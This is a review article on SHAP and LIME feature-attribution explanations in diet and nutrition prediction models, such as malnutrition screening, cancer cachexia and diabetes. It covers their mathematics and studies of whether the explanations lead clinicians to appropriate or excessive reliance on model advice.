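# Feature-attribution explanations and trust in machine-learning predictions about diet and nutrition

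## Dietary predictions, feature attributions and appropriate trust

A feature attribution explains one prediction from a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for how much it raised or lowered that prediction. For example, if a hospital model puts a patient's risk of malnutrition at 70%, an attribution might credit 25 percentage points of that to recent weight loss, 15 to poor food intake and 10 to a low body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared). In nutrition research the numbers usually come from SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs using Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory. The main alternative is LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs on nearby inputs.

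SHAP and LIME produce post-hoc explanations, which software computes after the model is trained. Some models are simple enough to read directly. *Development and validation of a machine learning–based model for diagnosing perioperative malnutrition* presents one for older adults with hip fractures as a points chart. Its example patient is 70 years old, with a BMI of 24 and an albumin level (a blood protein) of 35 grams per litre. These and five other findings total 418 points, which the chart converts into a 19% chance of malnutrition. The chart is the whole model, so it needs no post-hoc explanation. A model built from hundreds of decision trees has no equivalent chart, so researchers use SHAP or LIME to explain it.

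Developers hope that an attribution will help a dietitian or patient act on correct predictions and discard wrong ones, but researchers disagree about whether it does. Some expect people who can see the reasons for a prediction to notice when those reasons are bad. Others think a plausible list of reasons persuades people regardless of its quality, and a third group expects a benefit only when something makes people think before they accept the advice. There is little direct evidence from nutrition, because many studies train a model on nutritional data and report its SHAP charts, but few show the charts to dietitians and record their decisions.

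### Four dietary decisions

Accreditation rules require US hospitals to screen inpatients for malnutrition. Most use a short questionnaire about weight loss and appetite, but questionnaires miss many cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* points out that they also fail when answers are missing, whereas a model can still estimate the risk from the rest of the health record. The Mount Sinai Health System in New York uses such a model, MUST-Plus, every day. It is a random forest (many decision trees whose results the software combines) that gives each inpatient a score between 0 and 1. Each hospital picks a threshold according to how many false alarms its staff can handle, and dietitians prioritize the patients above it. Hovering over a score shows the top factors behind it, often BMI, albumin, age and length of stay. For *Implementing a Machine Learning Screening Tool for Malnutrition*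 (2023), Besculides, Mazumdar and colleagues interviewed 17 of the 46 dietitians who use the scores.

A false alarm sends one of those dietitians to a patient who could have waited, sometimes when the team is short of staff, while a missed case delays treatment. One dietitian told the interviewers that the score picked up patients the team might otherwise not have seen until their sixth day. *Predicting malnutrition from longitudinal patient trajectories with deep learning* reports that malnourished patients have hospital stays that last twice as long and cost twice as much, up to 4.7 times the mortality of inpatients in general, and 1.6 times the readmissions within 30 days. These ratios explain why hospitals accept a fair number of false alarms, but they don't measure the harm from a single missed diagnosis, because severe illness causes both malnutrition and death.

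The number of missed cases and false alarms depends on how a model's scores are calibrated and where the threshold for flagging patients is set. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, found that MUST-Plus overestimated risk, and they adjusted its scores to match the observed frequency of malnutrition. The adjustment cut the model's sensitivity (the share of malnourished patients it flags) from 0.75 to 0.35 and raised its specificity (the share of other patients it leaves unflagged) from 0.74 to 0.93. Among 1,000 inpatients, of whom 230 are malnourished (about the rate in those hospitals), this would raise missed cases from roughly 58 to 150 and reduce false alarms from 200 to 54. Lowering the threshold would then catch some of the missed cases but also bring back some of the false alarms.

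Dietitians have good reason to question the flags raised by even a good model. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Hospital Malnutrition Screening* (Bernstein, Janeke and colleagues, 2025) describes a different model, developed on the records of 106,449 patients at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles by a team that included people from the company HealthLeap. When set to flag as many patients as the nurses' two-question screen did, the model found 52% of the malnutrition that dietitians later recorded on the first day in hospital, against 35% for the nurses' screen. But only 37% of the patients it flagged had a dietitian's record of malnutrition, though some of the rest may have been malnourished without anyone recording it.

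Oncologists and hospital nutrition teams face a similar choice with cancer cachexia, the involuntary loss of weight and muscle that accompanies many tumours. *“Metabolic fingerprints” of cachexia in lung cancer patients* (Frille, Arends and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians often overlook the condition, and cites an estimate that up to 20% of cancer patients die from the consequences of malnutrition rather than from the tumour. A patient whose wasting goes unnoticed may become too weak to continue cancer treatment. A false alarm is less harmful, probably leading to an extra assessment and some unnecessary supplements.

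In *Early Identification and Prognostic Stratification of Cancer Cachexia Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,796 hospitalized adults in China, 37% of whom had cachexia, and used SHAP to explain predictions for individual patients. They built one model for cancers in which cachexia is common and another for the rest. Both had an AUC of about 0.87 on the original patients. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, and random guessing scores 0.5. On 886 patients from a separate cohort, the scores fell to 0.744 and 0.694, so the models will probably make many more wrong rankings at a new hospital. The models classify cachexia that is already present on admission, despite the word "early" in the title. LuCaPET, a project by Frille and colleagues, has a harder target. It aims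 to use scans taken before treatment to predict which lung cancer patients will develop cachexia, and it includes research on how clinicians make sense of such predictions.

In diabetes, the user is often the patient, who may only be deciding what to eat for breakfast. People's blood sugar responds very differently to the same food. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the study that showed this clearly, in which Zeevi and colleagues monitored 800 people for a week over 46,898 meals. Zeevi's team trained a model on blood tests, body measurements, habits and gut bacteria, checked it on 100 new participants, and used it to design diets that lowered blood sugar after meals. In a later cohort of 1,002 people, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.77, which is high for nutrition but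 leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

A person with type 2 diabetes who asks an app about porridge will sometimes get a wrong forecast. One mistake leads to a glucose spike or a needlessly skipped breakfast. Repeated mistakes can shape a diet for months, and someone who uses the forecast to set an insulin dose faces a more immediate risk. Zhang and colleagues consider the trial evidence for AI in nutrition most mature in blood sugar control. In one trial, an AI-guided diet with feedback from a glucose monitor improved glycemic results compared with a Mediterranean diet. Such a trial tests the whole intervention, so it cannot isolate the effect of an explanation.

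Of the four decisions, food recommendation has the least clearly defined right answer. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that use knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, to keep suggestions within a person's constraints. For example, an app might propose dinners to someone who must limit salt and cannot eat nuts. The user can skip a dull dish, but may end up in an emergency room if the app overlooks the nuts. Between those extremes, it is hard to say what a right recommendation would be, because many dinners might do equally well. Researchers have to decide what counts as a good recommendation before they can test whether people follow good ones and reject bad ones.

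Two more tools show how much the consequences of a wrong prediction can vary. *Explainable machine learning model to predict refeeding syndrome* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts a complication that can follow when feeding restarts, to guide when to begin tube feeding in severe pancreatitis. Either error could hurt the patient, since underestimating the risk may bring on the complication and overestimating it prolongs the time without food. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Software Tool for Weight Management Experts (PRIMO)* (Fernandes, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for a slower decision, whether to change a weight-loss programme for a participant who is unlikely to succeed on it.

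These decisions differ in who can catch an error, as well as in how much harm it does. A dietitian who follows up on a malnutrition flag asks about appetite, examines the patient and makes her own diagnosis. The diner has no colleague to consult and often no source of information other than the app.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

The Shapley value began as a rule for dividing a team's gains among members who contribute unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies the rule to models and treats the inputs as the team members and the prediction as the gain to be divided.

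The calculation starts from a base value, the average prediction when nothing is known about the patient. It also uses the model's expected output for every possible combination of known inputs. Suppose a model has three inputs, weight loss (W), low intake (I) and low BMI (B), and a patient has all three. The expected output is 0.20 with nothing known, 0.40 with only W known, and 0.30 with only I or only B known. It is 0.60 with W and I, 0.50 with W and B, 0.40 with I and B, and 0.70 with all three.

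The share of the rise from 0.20 to 0.70 attributed to weight loss depends on which facts are already known. Weight loss adds 0.20 if it is considered first, but 0.30 if low intake is already known. SHAP averages the amount weight loss adds over every possible order of the three facts.

| Order of arrival | Added by W | Added by I | Added by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, I, B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| W, B, I | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
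| I, W, B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| I, B, W | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, W, I | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B, I, W | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. Write $F$ for the set of all inputs, $S$ for a set of inputs already known, and $v(S)$ for the model's expected output given $S$. The attribution for input $i$ is

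$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what input $i$ adds once the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before $i$. With three inputs the share is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 when $S$ holds both of the others. For weight loss this gives

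$$\phi_W=\tfrac13(0.40-0.20)+\tfrac16(0.60-0.30)+\tfrac16(0.50-0.30)+\tfrac13(0.70-0.40)=0.25$$

The three attributions, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, add up to 0.50, the difference between the base value and the prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values combine it with two other properties. The first is that an input missing from the explanation gets an attribution of zero. The second, consistency, is that if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of which other inputs are known, that input's attribution must not fall.

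A bar chart of the example would stack the contributions from the base value up to the prediction:

```
Average patient    0.20   ████
Weight loss       +0.25       █████
Low intake        +0.15            ███
Low BMI           +0.10               ██
This patient       0.70   ██████████████
```

A finding that lowered the risk, such as a good appetite, would get a bar pointing the other way. Papers usually call this chart a waterfall plot. *Interpretable machine learning-based predictive model for malnutrition in subacute post-stroke patients* shows one for a malnourished stroke patient and one for a well-nourished patient.

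The chart does not show the reader that the combination of weight loss and low intake mattered. In the example, weight loss alone would raise the risk by 0.20 and low intake alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.40. SHAP splits the extra 0.10 equally between them, so each bar is 0.05 longer than it would be for that finding alone.

*Development and Assessment of Assisted Diagnosis Models Using Machine Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes charts like this from a study of 2,660 older inpatients in China. One shows a patient whom the model classed as malnourished despite a normal BMI, mainly because of weight loss. A clinician can follow that up by asking about the weight loss. But Wang and colleagues defined malnutrition by criteria that include weight loss, BMI, calf circumference and food intake, and gave the model the same measurements as inputs, so the chart largely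 restates the diagnostic rule. In *Identification of key factors for malnutrition diagnosis in chronic gastrointestinal diseases*, Rischmüller, Caton and colleagues (2024) removed the diagnostic criteria and closely related inputs from a similar model, and its sensitivity fell by 19%. Huang and colleagues excluded variables directly related to the diagnosis from their cachexia models. SHAP charts from those models therefore have no bar for weight loss, so a clinician must consider it separately, and she cannot use either kind of chart to confirm that a patient is malnourished.

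Many papers also print a summary chart for the whole group of patients, and it is easy to mistake one for an explanation of a single case. The bars in *Development and Interpretability Analysis of a Stacking Ensemble Model for Early Prediction*, a study of nutritional risk in intensive care, show the average size of each input's SHAP value, ignoring the sign. The lowest albumin reading comes out on top. That tells a doctor which inputs the model leans on in general. For the patient in bed four, albumin may have raised the risk, lowered it or hardly moved it. (The model in that study combines several others, and the SHAP values describe only one of them.)

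The example took eight model outputs. Each extra input doubles the number, so the 23 variables that Wang and colleagues used would need more than eight million. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical for an arbitrary model. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that SHAP software therefore approximates, with a faster version for models made of decision trees. Most models cannot run with an input such as BMI missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. The usual shortcut treats the inputs as independent, but in malnutrition they are closely related. Eating little leads to weight loss, which lowers BMI, so some of the filled-in combinations will not occur in real patients.

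### How LIME fits a simple model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP. In its first illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME shows the doctor that sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor compares this with what she knows about flu and decides whether to accept the diagnosis.

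To produce such a list, LIME first turns the patient into a set of switches, one for each finding that a person would understand. It creates many altered copies of the patient by turning some switches off at random, and runs the original model on every copy. Next it weights the copies by closeness, so that one with a single finding removed counts for more than one with nearly everything removed. Finally it fits a simple model, normally a weighted sum of a handful of findings, to the outputs. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

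$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $z$ runs over the altered copies, $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness of a copy to the patient $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ short. Nothing here depends on what kind of model $f$ is. For a random forest of 1,000 trees and 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop.

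The malnutrition example shows how the results can differ from SHAP's. If nearly all the weight goes to the patient and to the three copies that lack one finding each, the outputs that matter most are 0.70 for the patient, 0.40 without the weight loss, 0.50 without the low intake and 0.60 without the low BMI. A weighted sum fits these four numbers exactly, with coefficients of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 and a starting value of 0.10. If all eight combinations get equal weight instead, the coefficients become 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which happen to match the SHAP values because this model has only one interaction, between two inputs. But the starting value is now 0.175, and the simple model predicts 0.675 for the patient instead of 0.70. The patient and the model are the same in both fits, so these differences come entirely from the definition of "nearby".

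The first set of coefficients also shows when each method is useful. If the dietitian suspects that somebody mistyped the patient's weight last month, she needs to know how far the predicted risk would fall without the weight loss if everything else stayed the same, which is 0.30. If she wants to know why this patient's predicted risk is so far above the average patient's, she needs the share of the gap attributed to weight loss, which is SHAP's 0.25. Neither figure is a forecast of what would happen if the patient regained the weight, because both describe only how the model behaves.

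*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) notes that LIME, unlike SHAP, does not guarantee contributions that exactly account for the gap between a prediction and the average. Lundberg and Lee traced this to LIME's weights, which its inventors had chosen by rule of thumb, and showed that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values under a different set of weights. Those weights force the fit to pass exactly through the points where no input is known and where every input is known. Of the other combinations, those with very few or very many known inputs count the most, whereas LIME weights combinations only by their closeness to the patient. With three inputs, the six combinations in the middle count equally, and the regression again returns 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, uses this method.

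### Trust, reliance and the weight of advice

Lundberg and Lee open their paper by stating that a correct interpretation of a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model, which means believing it will behave reasonably once in use, from trusting a prediction enough to act on it. Studies of explanations use the word "trust" for both stated trust, which people report, usually on a rating scale, and reliance, which is whether they follow a system's advice.

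Trust and reliance can easily differ. Some of the Mount Sinai dietitians wanted more freedom to override scores they believed were wrong, instead of having to see every patient above the threshold. A dietitian who must act on such a score relies on it without trusting it. Someone can also rate a tool highly in a survey without changing how they work. Users' opinions about accuracy can be unreliable too. The dietitians estimated that 50% to 70% of flagged patients turned out to be malnourished. In the records that Liou and colleagues analysed, the share was 47% before the adjustment. The comparison is rough because the interviews and records cover different periods and the hospitals used different thresholds, but it suggests that the dietitians, if anything, slightly overestimated the share. The interviews provide evidence from clinicians working in nutrition, but they concern a list of top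 factors that Besculides and colleagues do not attribute to SHAP or LIME, and nobody counted how often the list changed a decision.

Whether relying on advice helps the patient depends on whether the advice is right. Advice can be right or wrong, and relied on or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The wrong advice in the table concerns a patient with liver cirrhosis. Rischmüller and colleagues note that retained fluid can mask weight loss in this disease.

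| | Dietitian follows the advice | Dietitian rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right:** high score, patient is malnourished | Appropriate reliance: she assesses the patient | Underreliance: she passes the patient over |
| **Advice is wrong:** low score, fluid hides the weight loss | Overreliance: she passes the patient over | Appropriate reliance: she assesses the patient anyway |

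A study that reports only how often people followed the advice adds the two left-hand cells together. If the rate goes up after the researchers add a SHAP chart, the total cannot show whether the chart reduced underreliance or increased overreliance.

The share of correct decisions can also mislead. Suppose a model gives a dietitian 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she follows 60 of the 80 right ones and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 70 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows 72 of the right ones and rejects 2 of the wrong ones, making 74. But she now follows 90% of both the right and the wrong advice, so she no longer tells them apart, and she gained only because this model is usually right. At a hospital where the model does worse, the same habit would hurt her patients. A fair test of an attribution therefore needs to include enough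 wrong predictions and report results separately for right and wrong ones.

Counting who followed the advice works when the choice is yes or no. It does not show whether the advice had any influence, since a dietitian who agrees with the model may have thought the same all along. For numerical judgments, researchers can ask people for an estimate before they see the advice and for another one afterwards. The weight of advice is the share of the distance they moved:

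$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a dietitian first sets a patient's target at 1,800 kilocalories a day, the model recommends 2,200, and she settles on 2,100. She has moved 300 of the 400 kilocalories between her estimate and the model's, which gives a weight of 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 1,800 and 1 if she had adopted the model's figure. It is above 1 when a person overshoots the advice and below 0 when they move away from it. When the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case has to be excluded, even though the two agree completely. A mean weight of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone went halfway, or from one in which half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

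Weight of advice measures how far the dietitian moved towards the advice, but not whether the advice was accurate. Her score is 0.75 whether the patient needs 2,300 kilocalories, in which case her error fell from 500 to 200, or 1,900, in which case it rose from 100 to 200. To find out whether an attribution made her reliance more appropriate, a researcher has to know the patient's true needs and check whether the chart led her to give more weight to advice that was closer to the truth than her first estimate, and less to advice that was further away.

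## The case that attributions help people judge a prediction

A dietitian who sees only "malnutrition risk: 70%" can accept or ignore the number, but she can't challenge the reasoning behind it. People who favour attributions think a list of reasons would help her more, because she knows things about the patient that the model wasn't given. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) argue that clinicians in general need to know why a model made a prediction so that they can weigh it against the clinical evidence, explain it to colleagues and patients, and intervene when the model is wrong.

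The comparison is easiest when an input is false. If weight loss has the largest bar and the dietitian discovers that someone mistyped last month's weight, she knows that the main reason for the flag was wrong. Without the chart, she could have found the typo only by checking every entry in the record. An accurate input can also mislead. Albumin often falls because of inflammation rather than poor nutrition, so a dietitian who sees it at the top of the chart for a patient with pneumonia can discount it.

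In *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* (2022), clinicians considered a report of the most influential inputs critical because it let them compare the model's reasoning with their own. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular professionals, one clinician looked at a SHAP chart that ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, as the most important input and said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." This agreement is a fairly weak check, because NT-proBNP probably tops the chart for many heart patients, including some whose predictions are wrong. An unexpected result would have given the clinician more to investigate.

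Attributions can also help a dietitian explain a prediction to a patient. She may struggle to persuade him to drink supplements three times a day if she tells him only that the computer flagged him. If she can point to the six kilograms he has lost since spring, he has a reason to listen, and he can also correct her if he lost the weight on purpose.

A model can help patients only if staff act on its predictions, and supporters argue that attributions make this more likely. The Cedars-Sinai model found about one and a half times as much malnutrition as the nurses' screen. That advantage would disappear if dietitians followed up only two-thirds of its flags, chosen without regard to who was really malnourished. Supporters expect dietitians to dismiss fewer correct flags when attributions show sensible reasons for them.

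The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI in medical devices to produce output that users can interpret, starting on 2 August 2028 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In the United States, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device only if it is intended to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, one of the conditions listed in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

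If both halves of the argument are right, attributions should help clinicians catch more of the model's errors and dismiss fewer of its correct flags, reducing both overreliance and underreliance.

### The claim in a malnutrition model for stroke patients

Developers of nutrition models usually make this argument in a paper's discussion section. *Interpretable machine learning-based predictive model for malnutrition in subacute post-stroke patients* is a good example because it includes charts for individual patients. The model uses six inputs to identify malnutrition one to three months after a stroke: age, grip strength, stroke severity, independence in daily activities, difficulty swallowing, and whether the patient eats by mouth or through a tube. The developers built and tested it on 802 patients from one hospital in China. The AUC was 0.806 on the patients held back for testing and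 0.772 on 345 patients at a second hospital.

They write that patient-specific explanations are essential to "foster clinician trust" and to bring the model into routine care. They also want clinicians to use the attributions to choose treatments, such as strength training and protein supplements for patients with a weak grip.

One of their charts shows a malnourished patient with a score of 3.51, against a baseline of 0. Low independence contributed 2.62, tube feeding 0.91 and difficulty swallowing 0.30. If the score is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for this type of model, it corresponds to a risk of about 97%. A clinician could check the main reasons in a minute by looking for the tube and asking whether the patient can wash and dress without help.

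The other chart better illustrates how checking might work. It shows a patient who was not malnourished, with a score of −0.69, or a risk of about 33% on the same scale. The paper's text lists five inputs that lowered the score by a total of 0.93, from younger age (−0.40) to a milder stroke (−0.09). Since SHAP values must sum to the gap between the baseline and the prediction, the sixth input, grip strength, must have raised the score by about 0.24.

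That bar is worth checking because a weak grip (below 28 kilograms of force for men and 18 for women) is one of the signs in the developers' definition of malnutrition. A careful clinician might measure the patient's calf and ask about recent meals before accepting the low score. These checks would probably have confirmed the prediction for this patient, but they might reveal a missed case in another patient with the same pattern.

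The developers did not test any of this with clinicians. They measured how well the model ranked patients, how closely its predicted risks matched the observed rates, and how much benefit it might bring at different thresholds. None of those results depend on the SHAP charts. So the paper shows that an attribution can contain something worth checking, but not that a dietitian would notice it.

The treatment advice also goes beyond what SHAP can show. Tube feeding raised the first patient's score because the model had learned to associate it with malnutrition, but removing the tube from someone who can't swallow would leave them much worse off. Grip strength might be a sensible target for treatment, but clinicians would need a trial to know that. The developers acknowledge that their cross-sectional data can't establish causes.

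The same claim is common elsewhere in medicine. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, which presents a model for detecting thickened heart muscle, argues that SHAP rankings build trust by letting clinicians verify the model's logic. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* is more cautious. It warns that people without training can misinterpret SHAP charts, and acknowledges that the study did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use them.

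### An experiment with blood orders

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment that measured clinicians' decisions. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each written case, they made a decision, saw a system's advice, and decided again, so the researchers could calculate the weight of advice, a measure of how far the advice shifted their decisions.

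The experiment compared three displays, with six cases for each, in a counterbalanced design so that order effects would not favour one of them. One display gave only the result. Another added SHAP values, and the last added both SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. Every measure improved at each step:

| Average score | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and clinical interpretation |
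|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Stated trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Suppose a surgeon planned to order two units of blood and the system recommended four. At these averages, she would order 3.0 units after seeing the result alone, 3.2 after also seeing SHAP, and about 3.5 after seeing the result, SHAP and the interpretation. Adding SHAP raised the order somewhat, and adding the interpretation raised it by about as much again.

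The averages hide large differences between groups:

| Weight of advice | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (11) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (9) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (43) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments (24) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments (20) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency departments (14) | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

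(The other five clinicians worked in various departments.)

The faculty, who are the most senior doctors, gave the bare result the least weight. With the full explanation, they gave it as much weight as the residents, who are still in training, did. This fits the adoption argument if experienced doctors ignore a model mainly because they can't see the reasons for its advice. But the faculty may have given the bare result less weight because their own estimates were better, in which case moving further towards the advice could have made their orders worse. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only 11 faculty members.

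The results from the surgical departments fit the adoption argument less well. Surgeons' weight of advice barely changed when SHAP was shown, and the differences between the three displays were not statistically significant (p = 0.67). Yet their stated trust rose from 25.1 to 29.0 and then to 30.9, much like that of other doctors. Twenty clinicians are too few to rule out a moderate effect on their decisions, but someone who looked only at the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations worked about as well on surgeons as on other doctors.

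Clinicians also thought the system was better when it came with explanations. On a five-point scale, their agreement that it had "too much inconsistency" fell from 2.49 with the result alone to 1.84 with the full explanation. The reasons may have helped them see why the advice differed from case to case. A more complete display may also have made a better impression.

It is unclear how much of the final improvement came from the clinical content of the interpretation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports experiments in which members of the public and medical students compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method that removes one input at a time. Participants reported more trust in Occlusion-1, but after controlling for format, the researchers found this advantage only when they compared Occlusion-1 as text with SHAP as a chart. This suggests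 that people mainly preferred text. The clinicians in the blood-order experiment may also have responded partly to seeing the reasons in words. A display that put the SHAP values into plain sentences, without clinical interpretation, would have helped to separate the effect of the wording from that of the clinical content.

The biggest limitation of these averages is that they don't separate right advice from wrong, so they don't show whether the clinicians should have followed it. If all of the advice was right, the higher weight means the clinicians underrelied on it less, which is good evidence for the adoption argument. But it would provide no evidence about whether clinicians catch errors, because one who adopted every recommendation without reading the explanation would get a perfect score.

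If some of the advice was wrong, the averages may not show whether the explanations helped. Suppose five of the six cases had right advice and one had wrong advice. An average of 0.73 could come from clinicians who used the explanations as supporters hope, giving the right advice a weight of 0.84 and the wrong advice only 0.18. It could also come from clinicians who could not tell good advice from bad and gave both a weight of 0.73.

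In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues showed 19 intensive-care physicians both safe and unsafe recommendations with explanations, a design that could tell two such groups apart. A comparable nutrition experiment might ask dietitians to set energy targets while showing them a model's recommendations, some of them dangerously high for patients at risk of refeeding syndrome. The blood-order experiment used real clinicians and real SHAP output, but its results may not apply to dietitians, who often have more time to examine a patient than a doctor preparing for an operation.

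### A chatbot that explains diabetes risk

Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about trust in a study of diabetes risk, a topic closer to dietary care. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* describes a system that shows a patient's measurements, a predicted risk and the contribution of each factor. The system calculates the contributions with Kernel SHAP and several versions of LIME, then shows the attribution that does best on a test of whether changing the supposedly important inputs changes the prediction. Users can ask a chatbot about the results and click on a factor to see published evidence about it.

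Thirty healthcare professionals, 23 of them nurses, tried the system online. The researchers relied on participants' own descriptions of their jobs but tested their knowledge of diabetes. Comments from 28 of the 30 suggested that the scientific evidence increased their trust. Average trust ratings rose from 3.37 in the first task, an initial look at two patients, to 3.88 in the last, which focused on the chatbot. Samimi and colleagues conclude that the evidence "calibrated trust in the system's decisions".

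The study did not measure whether trust was calibrated, meaning high when a prediction is right and low when it is wrong. It had no control group that used the system without the evidence, so the rise might reflect growing familiarity. The ratings also aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers adapted the questions for the last task from a different questionnaire. They excluded people who asked the chatbot too few questions, which probably left a more enthusiastic group than a hospital would have.

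Participants' comments offer some support for the claim. Eight said they could not fully trust AI because it could not replace a clinician. One pointed out that a cited paper may not be sound and wanted to read it before trusting it. Such caution is sensible when using a fallible model, but a person can express general caution and still accept a particular wrong prediction.

One chart that built trust compared, for each important factor, the range of values among patients with the same prediction to the range in the medical literature. Seventeen participants said the overlap made them more confident. Samimi and colleagues had tried showing the 10th to 90th percentiles of patients' values but chose the 25th to 75th, partly because that range matched the medical one well. So some of the agreement that reassured participants came from how the researchers drew the chart. The evidence behind the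 help buttons was similarly slanted. The researchers acknowledge that it mostly supported the importance of the factors and left out conflicting findings.

The study can't isolate the effect of the chatbot, because no participants used the same explanations without it. Barbu and colleagues compared a chatbot with a dashboard that presented the same SHAP values for a heart disease model. Their five participants, who ranged from medical students to practising clinicians, saw strengths in both and did not clearly prefer either. Five people are too few to show which leads to better judgments.

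Samimi's team could have tested calibration with the model they already had. The model was right for 73.3% of the patients in its test data, so there were plenty of wrong predictions for participants to catch.

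## The case that attributions persuade without informing

Critics of attributions suspect that they make people more compliant without improving their judgment, which could also explain the results of the blood-order experiment.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations may not reflect how a model made its prediction. A second, simpler algorithm produces the explanation by imitating the complex model's outputs. The imitation can't be perfect, because if it were, the complex model would be unnecessary. Ghassemi and colleagues similarly point out that the explanation can be wrong as well as the model, which gives a clinician two possible errors to worry about. Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to nutrition, where attributing a prediction to the wrong food or biological factor could distort a patient's care.

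LIME fits the description of an imperfect imitation well, because its simple model may not reproduce the prediction exactly. SHAP values always add up to the prediction, but they can still obscure part of how the model reached it, such as the effect of two findings occurring together. Babic and colleagues add that some explanations change sharply after a tiny change in the inputs.

They worry more about "ersatz understanding", a clinician's false impression that she now understands the model better. People like to turn separate facts into a story, and a short list of reasons makes this easy. A dietitian who sees low albumin and poor appetite at the top of a chart may conclude that the patient's albumin fell because he stopped eating, when an infection caused both. She may then find a wrong prediction harder to reject than if she had seen only the number.

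In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) used real SHAP output to look for this false sense of understanding. Participants without technical expertise played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and each cell was shaded according to its SHAP value. Forty people did the task with a moderator and 107 did it online. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. The same thing happens when psychologists ask people to explain how a bicycle works, so SHAP may be no worse than other explanations in this respect. But dietitians are rarely asked to explain how a model works, so their inflated sense of understanding could last for years.

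*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results in which participants wrongly thought that Shapley explanations showed them how to get a different outcome. A person with diabetes could make the same mistake. If an app shows bread as the largest contributor to a predicted glucose spike, he may replace the bread with something else, although the chart contains no prediction for the new meal.

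Critics also argue that people read explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging each one on its content, a conclusion that *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes from an earlier study. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations, though these rationales were written text, not attributions. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied too much on explained advice in an experiment about carbohydrates in meals.

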